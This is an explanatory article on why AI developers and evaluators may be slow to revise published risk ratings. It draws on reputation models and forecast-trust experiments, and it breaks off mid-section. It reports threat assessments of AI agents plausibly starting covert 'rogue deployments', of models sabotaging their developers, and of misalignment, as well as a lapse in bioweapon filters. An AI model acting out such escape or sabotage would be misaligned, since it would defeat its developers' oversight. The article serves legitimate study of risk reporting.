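# Institutional incentives against updating published AI risk assessments

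## What a published AI risk assessment is and what it means to revise one

A published AI risk assessment is a public statement of how likely or how severe some harm from AI is. Companies that develop AI models publish these assessments, as do outside organisations that test the models and researchers who forecast how the technology will develop. The harms range from help with biological weapons to models that act against their developers' intentions. Because the models change within months, an assessment can be sound when published and out of date by the next quarter. Its author may then revise the judgment promptly, revise it late, or leave it unchanged. Institutional incentives against updating are the pressures on authors and their organisations to keep a judgment after the evidence has changed.

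### Who publishes assessments, and who uses them

Developers publish two main kinds of document. A system card comes out with a new model and contains its test results and safety ratings. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, issued a single card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. A risk report comes out periodically and covers all of a developer's models, including those that only its own staff use, as well as the safeguards around them, such as security against theft and the monitoring of users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said in the report that it expected to publish one every three to six months.

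Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk they saw, without arguing that it met a target fixed in advance. That ought to make revision easier. A safety case fails if the risk turns out to be higher than the target, whereas the next risk report can, at least on paper, just give a higher level.

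Outside evaluators review developers' documents and sometimes publish assessments of their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does both. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust against countermeasures.

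Forecasters give probabilities and dates. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one such probability, from the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Cotra (2026) gives a forecast about timing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the current acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

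A developer is the first user of its own rating. Its policy sets the levels of capability or risk at which it must take further action, and it uses the rating to determine whether it has reached one. Anthropic also wrote that its February report might serve some regulatory requirements. Investors are a newer audience. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) described how much of Anthropic's share prospectus dealt with the dangers of its own product. Competitors read these documents too, and Anthropic discloses some of its failures partly so that they will check for the same gaps.

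The ratings themselves are short. Anthropic's summary for February 2026 had four.

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and development, with dangerous acceleration | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups create novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

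The summary doesn't give probabilities for these phrases. A reader can tell that "low" means more risk than "very low" but has to guess how much more, and two careful readers' guesses may differ by a factor of ten. For sabotage, Anthropic applied its phrase separately to the risk its systems add to that from other developers and to the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices.

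### Revision, correction, replacement and silence

A revision changes a judgment because new evidence has come in, whereas a correction changes a statement that was wrong from the start. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contained one of each.

The revision concerned misalignment, meaning behaviour driven by something other than what the developer intended. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It let the February rating stand as an assessment of the risk at that time.

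Anthropic did revise the weapons rating, restating the risk its models had posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". It did so because it had discovered that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and grade them. The February report had not considered those platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that about 50,000 people had access to them.

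Both changes followed from something the company learned later, so new information alone does not distinguish a revision from a correction. A better test is whether the author still considers the old statement accurate for the date it was made. Issuing a correction means admitting a mistake, which a revision need not involve, so an author who fears looking careless has an incentive to present a correction as a revision.

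Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of increased uncertainty, though it wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026), a critical reader of the document, thought that uncertainty about the reasoning was enough to justify the higher rating, even for someone who broadly accepted the company's claims. A rating can therefore rise because its author trusts the argument less, without a new estimate of the danger.

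Many corrections do their author almost no harm. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from an older one. Other corrections affect the evidence for a rating. In February Anthropic reported that none of 16 surveyed employees believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold for automating entry-level research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, so only 15 answers supported the claim. METR still agreed with the rating.

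Replacement happens when a developer publishes a new document for a new model and leaves the old one unchanged. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appeared two months after the February report, with a rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models". The February rating of Opus 4.6 did not change, and METR noted that its review of the February report did not cover the newer model. OpenAI mixes the two practices. Its *Deployment safety* page lists cards for new models alongside addenda and dated updates to existing cards. Replacement is a natural way to handle a new product, but it makes changes of mind hard to trace, because someone who compares the February and April ratings is comparing two models as well as two judgments.

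When an author publishes nothing further about an assessment, readers can't tell whether the author reviewed it and found no reason to change it, or never reviewed it. A publication schedule at least limits how long that uncertainty can last.

### Why the assessments age quickly

A risk assessment starts to age before it is published. Anthropic (2025) based its pilot report largely on evidence up to 20 August of that year and released it ten weeks later, on 28 October. The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when drafting began. The gap was shorter for the August 2026 report, which covered the period up to 15 July and was published on 14 August. Mowshowitz commented that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

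Models keep changing after an assessment is published. Anthropic warned in its April update that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, so conclusions about one model do not automatically apply even to a similar successor. It expected to redo the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the result. METR also expected its finding on rogue deployments to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

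Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the model fails it. Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill, and the company concluded that these tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out that a model has reached its next threshold. On one task, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup of low-level code, when a 300-fold speedup was considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic came to base its determination mainly on the survey of 16 employees. By August, it was less confident about its newest internal model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements.

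On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out the threshold for AI research now takes assessments "more subjective than we would like". This subjectivity makes individual ratings less accurate and leaves more room for any interest the author has in the answer, because staff impressions constrain what the author can write less than a failed test does.

Finally, incidents can happen at any time. A document published in February cannot account for the disclosures that changed the misalignment rating in August.

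### Good reasons for leaving a rating alone

An unchanged rating does not prove that an institution is reluctant to revise it, because the new evidence may be weak. Anthropic researchers who search for alarming behaviour in test scenarios advise caution about how often they find it, since they look for interesting failures and tailor the scenarios to particular models. A striking transcript should change a view of real-world risk only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and the model would behave there as it did in the test.

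The employee survey had a different weakness. Its lowest option was a chance below 50%, so a respondent who put the odds at one in a thousand and another who put them at two in five would have chosen the same answer. METR also objected that the survey's wording might nudge staff towards low answers, and that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose first answers implied higher risk. Evidence this coarse gives little support for either the original rating or a change to it.

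Sometimes later evidence supports the old judgment better than the original evidence did. Based on the February report alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research. By the time METR finished its review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months with no credible report of it automating a risky field of research, and METR's own tests also supported the rating. METR therefore endorsed the rating but criticised the argument for it. Keeping the rating was right in this case, but a reader who saw only that it was unchanged would not have known that the evidence for it had changed.

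False alarms are another reason to wait before revising a rating. When Anthropic used a model to search the unfiltered contractor conversations for harmful biological content, the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Raising the rating because of the raw count would have been a reaction mostly to the company's own work. Anthropic did restate the rating, but because a gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months made other unnoticed gaps more likely.

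Readers can compare ratings over time only if the words and thresholds keep their meaning, so an author may reasonably keep a slightly outdated scale. Anthropic gave up some of this comparability in 2026, when it changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company then reported that its models might provide significant uplift to such actors but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may track the danger better, but readers can no longer compare the later finding with the earlier one.

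Sluggish updating means moving a stated judgment less, or later, than the evidence warrants. If the evidence justifies going from 2% to 10%, an author who publishes 4% is sluggish, and so is one who publishes 10% half a year late. To identify a case, an observer has to know what the evidence warranted at the time, and even people who have seen the evidence often disagree about that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR added that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

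When revisions are slow, there are three suspected causes. The first is reputation, since an expert who changes a published judgment may look less able or less honest to the people whose opinion matters. The second is commitment to a past decision. People who have acted on a judgment may keep defending it after the evidence no longer supports it. The third is the duties attached to a rating, because admitting that a model has crossed a threshold can oblige a developer to produce new analysis, add safeguards or delay a product.

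### Judgments that no outcome settles

In many fields, people can eventually tell from events when a forecaster has been slow to update. If someone gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred of them, so an error soon becomes clear.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers a single event over the next decade. Suppose one forecaster gives 10%, another gives 1%, and the decade passes safely. The first had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, a ratio of 1.1, so an observer who initially found them equally credible should now favour the second by about 52 to 48. The safe decade would be almost no evidence about which of them was right, and if the catastrophe had happened, there might be no one left to assess the forecasts.

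A verbal rating is even harder to check, since "very low" is compatible with any single outcome. The way developers define the risk can also make a rating hard to check. Anthropic's sabotage rating is largely about actions that would make some later catastrophe more likely, for example by raising its probability by half, and nobody observes such a change directly, even in hindsight. If a developer raises its rating, tightens its safeguards and nothing happens, the warning may have worked or it may have been unnecessary.

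Claims about capabilities and dates are easier to test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared METR's findings on the pace of AI research with the published scenario *AI 2027* and judged that events were running several months ahead of the scenario. When a forecast includes dated intermediate steps, this kind of comparison can show that it was wrong within a year or two.

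Errors in catastrophic-risk ratings mostly come to light because someone looks for them. No attack had revealed the missing filters before Anthropic disclosed them to the public. Outside reviewers also look for errors, on terms they negotiate with the companies. METR let participants in its four-company exercise withdraw silently, and acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of the February report, but METR published it without redactions.

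Because there are so few outcomes to check AI risk assessments against, the evidence on slow updating is mostly indirect. It comes from formal models of experts who care about their reputations, experiments on audiences and decision makers, and professions whose forecasts can be compared with outcomes. For AI itself, dated documents from 2025 and 2026 show when judgments changed, and laws and company policies determine the consequences of changing a rating.

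## Models of why an expert would stick to an early judgment

A single outcome is a poor test of a forecaster, because someone can judge badly and be lucky. In *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, Christiano (2018) argued that observers learn more by comparing people's earlier beliefs with their later ones, because the later beliefs draw on more information and depend less on luck. But once people know that observers judge them this way, reporting a full change of mind makes their earlier judgment look worse.

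### The price of a full update

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a forecaster called Bob who puts the chance of a recession at 75% in January but believes it is 50% by February. Suppose a rival, Alice, has said 50% from the start. A common scoring rule squares the forecast's distance from the outcome, counting a recession as 1 and no recession as 0, so lower scores are better. Bob's January forecast scores 0.06 if the recession comes and 0.56 if it doesn't, while Alice's scores 0.25 either way. If 50% is the right belief in February, Bob still has an even chance of beating her. Comparing both January forecasts with Bob's February belief removes this luck and shows that he was off by 25 points and she by none.

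Bob concedes this at once if he reports 50%, but keeps his even chance of looking smarter than Alice if he stays at 75%. He has a reason to stay at 75% if his audience judges him only on January's forecast, and to go straight to 50% if it judges him only on February's. If his audience cares about both, he does best somewhere in between, and might say 70%.

Christiano expected this incentive to work mostly through unconscious bias, and to affect reasonable people. Bob may say 70% while believing 50%, or the incentive may have biased him into believing 70%. He publishes the same numbers in both cases, so readers can use them to detect that his reports change too slowly, but not to determine why.

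Slow reporting tends to make a forecaster's revisions predictable. A forecaster who expects to say 50% next month should say 50% now, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later. If a forecaster moves from 75% to 70% and observers can predict that the estimate will keep falling, the forecaster probably hasn't reported the full change in belief.

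A steady drift is weaker evidence of slow updating than it looks, though, and Christiano gave a counterexample. In it, a forecaster starts at 10% for an event that, if it is coming, has a 1% chance each day of producing a visible sign. On the first day there is a one in a thousand chance that the sign appears and the probability jumps to 100%. Otherwise it slips to 9.91%. The probability-weighted average of the two is exactly 10%, so the forecaster is updating correctly. Yet the sign usually doesn't appear, and the published number then falls a little every day, roughly halving every 70 days. Forecasts that an AI catastrophe will happen by some date can behave like this, so a long run of small reductions in one of them would not show that the forecaster was updating too slowly.

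Christiano thought that people also commonly keep their original 75% until the last moment they can defend it, which he considered worse than making a small update. An audience is less likely to notice this, and it does more damage. A reader who knows that Bob usually reports a fifth of his real change can multiply his five-point move by five and arrive at 50%, but if Bob stays at 75%, the reader cannot tell how much his view has changed.

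Replying to Christiano, Mowshowitz took a harsher view of Bob and called publishing 70% while believing 50% dishonest update reporting. Mowshowitz also argued that an audience that punishes visible inconsistency rewards vagueness, because people who make few clear statements and let the record of old ones disappear are hard to catch in a contradiction.

Mowshowitz described someone who games the audience on purpose, whereas Christiano was mainly worried about people who would be dismayed to learn that they were doing it. A developer that has to choose between "very low" and "low" cannot publish a small update, so updating slightly and doubling down usually both leave the rating unchanged.

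### Why a fair audience may penalise honesty

Christiano's argument depends on an audience that thinks less of people who change their minds. A calculation much simpler than the published models discussed below illustrates why such an audience need not be unfair or confused.

Suppose half of all experts are able. An able expert's first judgment is right 80% of the time, and anyone else's is right 60% of the time. Every expert later learns the truth and reports it. Among 100 able experts and 100 others, 140 can repeat their first judgment, 80 of them able, and 60 have to change it, 20 of them able. The audience sees who changed, so it should put the chance that an expert is able at 57% for those who repeated their judgment and 33% for those who changed it.

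Every change in this example replaces a false statement with a true one. The audience still has good reason to lower its opinion of an expert who changes, because needing to change is evidence of a worse first judgment. An expert who discovers an error can avoid the drop from 57% to 33% by repeating the error until someone else finds out the truth. If every expert in that position does this, they all look consistent, and the audience goes back to rating everyone at 50%. The audience then learns nothing about the experts' ability and doesn't receive the corrections.

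### Bold at first, stubborn later

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, showed how this pressure can change over a career. They modelled a manager who invests in a project over several periods while receiving noisy information about its profitability. More capable managers receive more precise information. Observers in the market see the manager's investments but not the information, and they infer the manager's ability from how much the investments change between periods.

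At first, everyone has the same general expectation about the project. A manager with precise information has good reason to depart from it, so a large move looks like a sign of ability. Later, a capable manager would already have learned most of what there is to know, so a large move suggests that the earlier investments were mistakes.

A numerical example illustrates the reversal. Suppose two honest experts estimate the same quantity, each starting with a standard deviation of 1. Each observation gives the ordinary expert as much information as that starting knowledge, and gives the able expert four times as much. If *h* is this ratio, the variance that remains after *n* observations is 1/(1 + *nh*). The typical change in an expert's estimate is the square root of the fall in that variance.

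| Typical change in the estimate | Ordinary expert | Able expert |
|---|---|---|
| After the first observation | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| After the second | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| After the third | 0.29 | 0.18 |

An able expert revises their judgment more at first and less later. A manager who wants to look able will imitate this pattern, exaggerating new information early and later becoming too reluctant to act on it. Prendergast and Stole found that both distortions arise purely because the market is learning about the manager's competence. They occur even when rewards do not rise especially steeply for the best managers or fall especially steeply for the worst.

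If the same logic holds for risk assessments, a new evaluator would tend to publish striking first findings, and an established one would change its ratings too little. The model doesn't predict whether the exaggerated first judgment would be too alarming or too reassuring.

In *Experimenting with career concerns*, Halac and Kremer study a manager who learns privately how a project is going and may delay quitting it if admitting failure would hurt the manager's reputation. This distortion tends to increase with the project's expected quality when managers learn from bad news, such as a default. AI risk assessors also learn a good deal from bad news, such as incidents, so by analogy the ratings that people trusted most at the outset could be the slowest to change. The results differ when managers learn from good news instead.

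### When changing one's mind is a sign of ability

In Prendergast and Stole's model, admitting that an earlier choice was bad always hurts. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, found that it can help if able experts' information also improves faster. Li's example is a consultant who advises the owner of a company on an investment, in five steps:

1. The project is good or bad with equal probability, and the consultant is either smart or mediocre. Only the consultant knows which.
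2. The consultant receives a first signal about the project and reports it. A smart consultant's signal is right with probability *p*₀, which is more than a half. A mediocre consultant's is no better than a coin toss.
3. A better signal arrives and the consultant reports again. This signal is right with probability *p*₁ for a smart consultant and *r* for a mediocre one, where *p*₁ is at least as high as *r* and *r* is more than a half.
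4. The owner decides whether to invest, and then everyone learns whether the project was good.
5. The process repeats with a new project. The owner now pays what the consultant's advice is expected to be worth, given how smart the consultant seems.

The owner cannot write a contract that pays for accuracy, so the consultant's only reward for the first pair of reports is a better reputation when the next project comes along.

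To illustrate with numbers that are not Li's, suppose half of consultants are smart, *p*₀ is 70%, *p*₁ is 90%, and *r* is 70%. If everyone reports honestly, the owner should put the chance that a consultant is smart at 64% if the consultant was right twice, 44% if they moved from wrong to right, 32% if they moved from right to wrong, and 17% if they were wrong twice. Consistency therefore raises a consultant's rating when the final report is right and lowers it when the final report is wrong.

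Suppose a mediocre consultant's two signals disagree. The second signal is right 70% of the time, so honestly reporting a change of mind leads to an average rating of 40%. Repeating the first report gives a 30% chance of a 64% rating and a 70% chance of a 17% rating, for an average of 31%. If pay rises in proportion to the rating, the consultant earns more on average by being honest.

Pay may not be proportional to a consultant's rating. If a bad investment loses about 5.4 times as much as a good one earns, the owner will invest only after two good reports from someone at least 50% likely to be smart, and advice from anyone with a lower rating is worthless. The mediocre consultant then gets nothing from changing the report, since ratings of 44% and 32% are both too low. Repeating the first report pays off in the 30% of cases where it proves right.

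As mediocre consultants begin to gamble on repeating their first report, fewer of them change it, and the owner comes to see a correct change as a sign of a smart consultant. The rating for a correct change rises above 50%, which gives mediocre consultants a reason to report honestly again. With these numbers, mediocre consultants in equilibrium repeat their first report in about 36% of the cases where their signals disagree. Smart consultants always report the change, because when their signals disagree the second is right about 79% of the time, and repeating the first report would usually make them wrong twice. Before learning how the project turned out, the owner rates a consultant who changed at 52% and a consistent one at 49%.

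Changing one's mind is then a sign of ability, yet some mediocre experts still refuse to do it. Li explained this apparent paradox by the size of the reward for being right twice. Experts who have less confidence in their new evidence are more willing to contradict it for a chance at that reward. More generally, an observer should think better of the expert who changed if mediocre experts whose signals disagree repeat their first judgment more than (2*p*₀ − 1)(2*p*₁ − 1) of the time. In this example that threshold is 32%.

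Li identified several conditions under which the results are different:

- If first signals are poor even for smart experts, an early mistake says little about ability, and everyone reports honestly.
- If pay rises in proportion to perceived ability, consistency remains the better sign whenever mediocre experts sometimes suppress their second signal.
- If mediocre experts' information improves faster, a smart expert whose signals disagree has less confidence in the second one than a mediocre expert would. Once first signals are good enough, both types repeat their first report, and the second report is worthless to the owner.
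- If experts don't know their own ability, consistency always signals high ability in the model's equilibrium.

The distortion can be large even when very few experts are smart. In one of Li's examples, only one expert in a thousand is smart. A smart expert's first signal is right 95% of the time and the second is always right. A mediocre expert's first signal is useless and the second is right 90% of the time. When the two signals disagree, mediocre experts still report the first about half the time to look smart, even when their pay is proportional to their perceived ability.

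Li suggested that audiences may value changes of mind more in forecasting financial crises or preparing for natural disasters, where errors do great damage, and consistency more in routine work such as predicting demand for an existing product. Catastrophic risk from AI resembles the disasters in its stakes. But assessors whose tests no longer give clear results may not know how good their own judgment is, and in Li's analysis that makes consistency a better signal than a change of mind.

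Li also assumed that good and bad projects were equally likely, so that nobody would have a reason to distort the first report. When one answer is much more likely in advance, a mediocre expert is tempted to give it regardless of the signal, because smart experts will usually give it too. If most people expect a new AI model to cause no catastrophe, mediocre assessors would likewise be tempted to give it a reassuring first risk rating.

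### How outcome checks restore the incentive to revise

In Li's model, the truth always becomes known before the expert's next job. Another illustration, also separate from Li's model, shows how much this assumption affects what an audience should infer about an expert. In it, half of experts are able, and everyone's first judgment is right 60% of the time. Everyone then makes an independent second judgment and reports it. The second judgment is right 95% of the time for able experts and still only 60% for the rest. The table gives the probability an audience should assign to an expert being able.

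| | Final report proves right | Final report proves wrong | Outcome never known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert kept the first judgment | 61% | 11% | 53% |
| Expert changed it | 61% | 11% | 46% |

When the outcome becomes known, the audience puts the probability that an expert is able at 61% if the expert moved from wrong to right, and at 11% if the expert stayed wrong. Consistency doesn't affect this rating, because able and less able experts were equally good at the first judgment. When the outcome stays unknown, the audience can judge experts only by their consistency. Able experts are consistent 59% of the time and less able ones 52%, so an expert who changes their mind is rated seven points lower than one who doesn't.

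In one example, an able expert's second look contradicts the first and has about a 93% chance of being right. If the outcome will become known, the expert's average rating is 58% after reporting the change and 15% after hiding it. If the outcome will never become known, hiding the change gives the higher average rating, 53% compared with 46%. Reporting the change is the better choice when the outcome has more than about a 14% chance of becoming known.

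This calculation assumes that the audience expects honest reports and that the expert wants only the highest average rating. The other experts still have no reason to change their minds, because two equally accurate looks that disagree cancel out, so the audience loses no accuracy if these experts keep their early judgment. Outcome checks therefore restore the incentive to revise for experts whose revisions are informative, and can do so even when a check is fairly unlikely.

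Many ratings of catastrophic AI risk don't offer even that chance. Claims about capabilities and dates usually do, so they should be easier to revise.

If the outcome will never be known, an expert's reputation in these models depends only on whether the two reports match. Every expert then has a reason to produce whichever pattern the audience prefers, regardless of the evidence. If the audience admired changes of mind for their own sake, experts would revise their reports unnecessarily. This complicates any attempt to reward revision, including the choice Li also studied between asking for reports along the way and asking for one at the end.

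### One expert, one motive

These models describe a single expert who wants to appear competent. An AI developer's risk rating comes from an organisation, where some people write the assessment, others approve it, and others sell the product. Among the rating's readers, customers and investors may prefer a low one, while safety researchers may think more highly of a company that publishes a worrying one. People who join after the first assessment may have little of their own reputation at stake in it, even though the company's reputation still is.

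Comparing how quickly an author raises and lowers ratings might help to separate these motives. An author who wants to look consistent has a reason to resist changes in either direction, while one who wants to sell a model, or to avoid the duties that come with a higher rating, has a reason to resist only increases. If a developer lowered its ratings promptly and raised them late, concern for consistency would be a poor explanation by itself, though the evidence for the lower ratings might also have been clearer.

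The models also assume that the audience knows how accurate each type of expert is and calculates the probabilities correctly. Real readers of a risk report don't know these accuracy rates, and they may judge an expert who changes position more or less harshly than the calculations imply. Economists have tested reputational reporting in the laboratory, where they can control what the audience knows.

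A model of this kind can prove that sticking to an early judgment would serve an expert's interests under stated conditions, but not that any particular expert acted for that reason. Prendergast and Stole related their results to psychological research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. To an observer, someone who keeps a judgment to avoid that discomfort may look the same as someone protecting a reputation.

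Records of accuracy can also mislead. Li pointed out that if able experts are rare and everyone reports honestly, many changes of mind will be wrong, and experts who change their minds will tend to make larger errors even though nobody is biased. Lower accuracy among experts who revised would therefore not prove that they had revised too readily.

Consistent reports are just as ambiguous, because the owner cannot tell from them whether the consultant's two signals agreed. In the numerical version of Li's model above, where mediocre consultants repeat their first report in 36% of the cases where their signals disagree, about two thirds of all consultants give two matching reports. In only about 13% of those pairs did the second signal contradict the first.

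## Experiments on how audiences judge people who change a forecast

Weather forecasters usually issue several forecasts for the same storm, and the later ones are more accurate on average. Some forecasters still hold back changes because they fear confusing people and reducing trust. In October 2016, forecasters warned on a Wednesday that historic winds would hit western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics around the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. Burgeno (2019), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency On User Trust*, used this case to introduce three experiments on whether people lose trust when a forecast changes.

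### Snow forecasts and school closures

The participants were psychology students at the University of Washington, who advised schools on whether to close for snow. Each round had four steps:

1. On "Monday" the participant saw a forecast of Wednesday's snowfall in inches.
2. On "Tuesday" the same provider issued a second forecast for Wednesday, which either repeated Monday's number or changed it.
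3. The participant advised the school to close or stay open. The instructions were to close if they expected six inches or more.
4. The participant learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecast on a six-point scale.

Participants started with 120 points. They lost 2 points each time they closed a school and 6 each time they kept one open in heavy snow, so closing made sense whenever the chance of heavy snow was above a third. Participants with high scores received cash.

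There were 24 rounds, 16 of which counted towards the results. Four invented providers each supplied the forecasts for six rounds. In the rounds that counted, each provider either always repeated its Monday forecast on Tuesday or always changed it. Half of the Tuesday forecasts were exactly right, and the rest were off by two inches and pointed to the wrong decision. After exclusions, the three experiments had 363, 162 and 158 participants.

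| Average trust after the outcome (1 to 6) | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Changing the forecast lowered trust by an average of 0.14 points in the first experiment, 0.20 in the second and 0.35 in the third. Being wrong lowered it by 0.42, 0.39 and 0.45. Inaccuracy lowered trust more than inconsistency in all three experiments, but the two effects were close in the third. In that experiment every change crossed the six-inch line and so reversed the advice a participant should give, while only half of the changes did in the earlier ones. Burgeno thought this might explain why changing the forecast lowered trust more in the third experiment. If so, a changed AI risk rating may reduce trust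 in its author more when it crosses a threshold that requires action.

Burgeno focused mainly on the choice between updating and holding steady, and compared changed forecasts that proved right with unchanged ones that proved wrong. Participants trusted the changed forecasts more, by 0.29 points in the first experiment and 0.19 in the second. The 0.10-point gap in the third could have been due to chance. Burgeno concluded that forecasters who care about trust should update.

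That comparison assumes that the new information is correct, which a forecaster can't know on Tuesday. Suppose the snowfall will match either Monday's forecast or the new information. Based on the third experiment's ratings, publishing the change gains 0.10 points of trust if the new information is right (3.21 instead of 3.11) and loses 0.81 if it is wrong (2.89 instead of 3.70). A forecaster who cared only about trust would have to be about 89% sure of the new information before publishing it. The same calculation gives about 65% for the first experiment and 75% for the second, though in those experiments, when a changed forecast proved wrong, Monday's forecast had been wrong too.

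The averages are too imprecise to take these percentages literally. Still, they suggest that the forecasters' fear had some basis, even though inaccuracy reduces trust more than inconsistency does. A forecaster who wants schools to make good decisions should publish the change much sooner than one who wants to be trusted.

Participants also rated their trust before they knew the outcome, which readers of most catastrophic-risk ratings never learn. Burgeno reported that inconsistency mattered even less at that stage, but the standardised effects behind this conclusion appear to come from two different formulas. In rating points, the penalty for inconsistency was almost the same before the outcome (0.14, 0.19 and 0.32) as after it.

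Changed forecasts also had benefits. Participants treated Tuesday's forecast as a replacement for Monday's. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by about 0.1 inches or less. They also took a change as a sign of uncertainty and expected a wider range of outcomes, so a provider that hid the change would have removed a reason for caution. In the third experiment, when the final forecast was four inches, 5% of participants advised closing if Monday's forecast had also been four inches, compared with 25% if it had been six.

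Distrust also did not build up over a provider's six rounds. Burgeno suggested that participants might have distrusted the inconsistent forecast rather than its provider. If the same were true of AI risk ratings, the reputational incentive to avoid changing them would be weaker, but six rounds with an invented company may be too few to damage a reputation.

*The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates* (Burgeno, 2022) added a fourth experiment with real historical forecasts, whose errors and changes varied naturally. Inconsistency again damaged trust less than inaccuracy did, and it seemed to help people make decisions. Half the participants also saw a reliable probability of heavy snow, which increased this benefit. The paper also described an earlier experiment in which two forecasters gave different numbers for the same storm. Their disagreement did not substantially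 reduce trust, although inaccuracy did. People may attribute disagreement between sources to a difficult situation, but blame a single source when it changes its forecast.

### Expecting a revision to continue

People also use a revision to guess how a forecast will change next. In one experiment, 62 Norwegian students read that a climate scientist had put the probability of about 3°C of warming by 2100 at 70%. Those who read that the scientist's earlier figure was 60% expected the next one to be about 75%, while those who read that it was 80% expected about 62%. Only 16% of answers across this question and a similar one about sea level matched the scientist's latest figure.

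The tendency to expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction is called the trend effect. If a forecaster reported each change of belief in full, later forecasts would not, on average, move further in that direction.

Participants might have expected the trend to continue because they thought human forecasters change their minds too slowly. A second experiment tested this by telling some of its 243 American participants that the forecasts came from a computer model. About 68% of this group expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a human scientist. This belief about human forecasters therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though some participants may have assumed that computer models also catch up gradually.

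The effect also appeared with ratings in words or colours, which are closer to those AI developers publish. Researchers told 78 students about three mountains whose landslide risk was rated on a scale from green (low) through yellow (moderate) to red (high). All three were now yellow, but two weeks earlier one had been green, one yellow and one red. About 68% thought that people below the mountain that had been green would be more worried than people below the one that had been red. A landslide expert might well have said the opposite, since the mountain that had been red had recently been more dangerous.

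Another experiment used earthquake risks in two cities. Some participants read about only one city. Those told that its risk had risen from 20% to 35% were no less worried than those told that its risk had fallen from 60% to 45%. Participants who saw the cities side by side were less worried about the one with the lower risk. Seeing both cities helped people notice the level of risk, but most of them still expected each trend to continue.

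The trend effect could make a small upward revision seem more alarming than it should. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", a reader who projected the change forward would have expected "moderate" next, although Anthropic had attributed the change to greater uncertainty. An author who expects this reaction has a reason to wait until the evidence justifies the higher rating that readers will infer. The same effect makes a small reduction seem more reassuring than it should, so it does not discourage all revisions.

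If authors report only part of each change, as Christiano feared, readers are right to expect further changes in the same direction. That expectation makes the next small revision more alarming and authors even more reluctant to publish it. An author could try to break this cycle by stating that the new rating already reflects everything known and is as likely to fall as to rise. These experiments did not test such a statement. Participants also had to predict the next forecast right after seeing two numbers, which may have led them to extrapolate more than they would in ordinary reading.

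### Refusing to back down

A changed snow forecast comes without an explanation, but in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, John, Jeong and colleagues (2019) studied situations where the audience can see the evidence against someone's original position.

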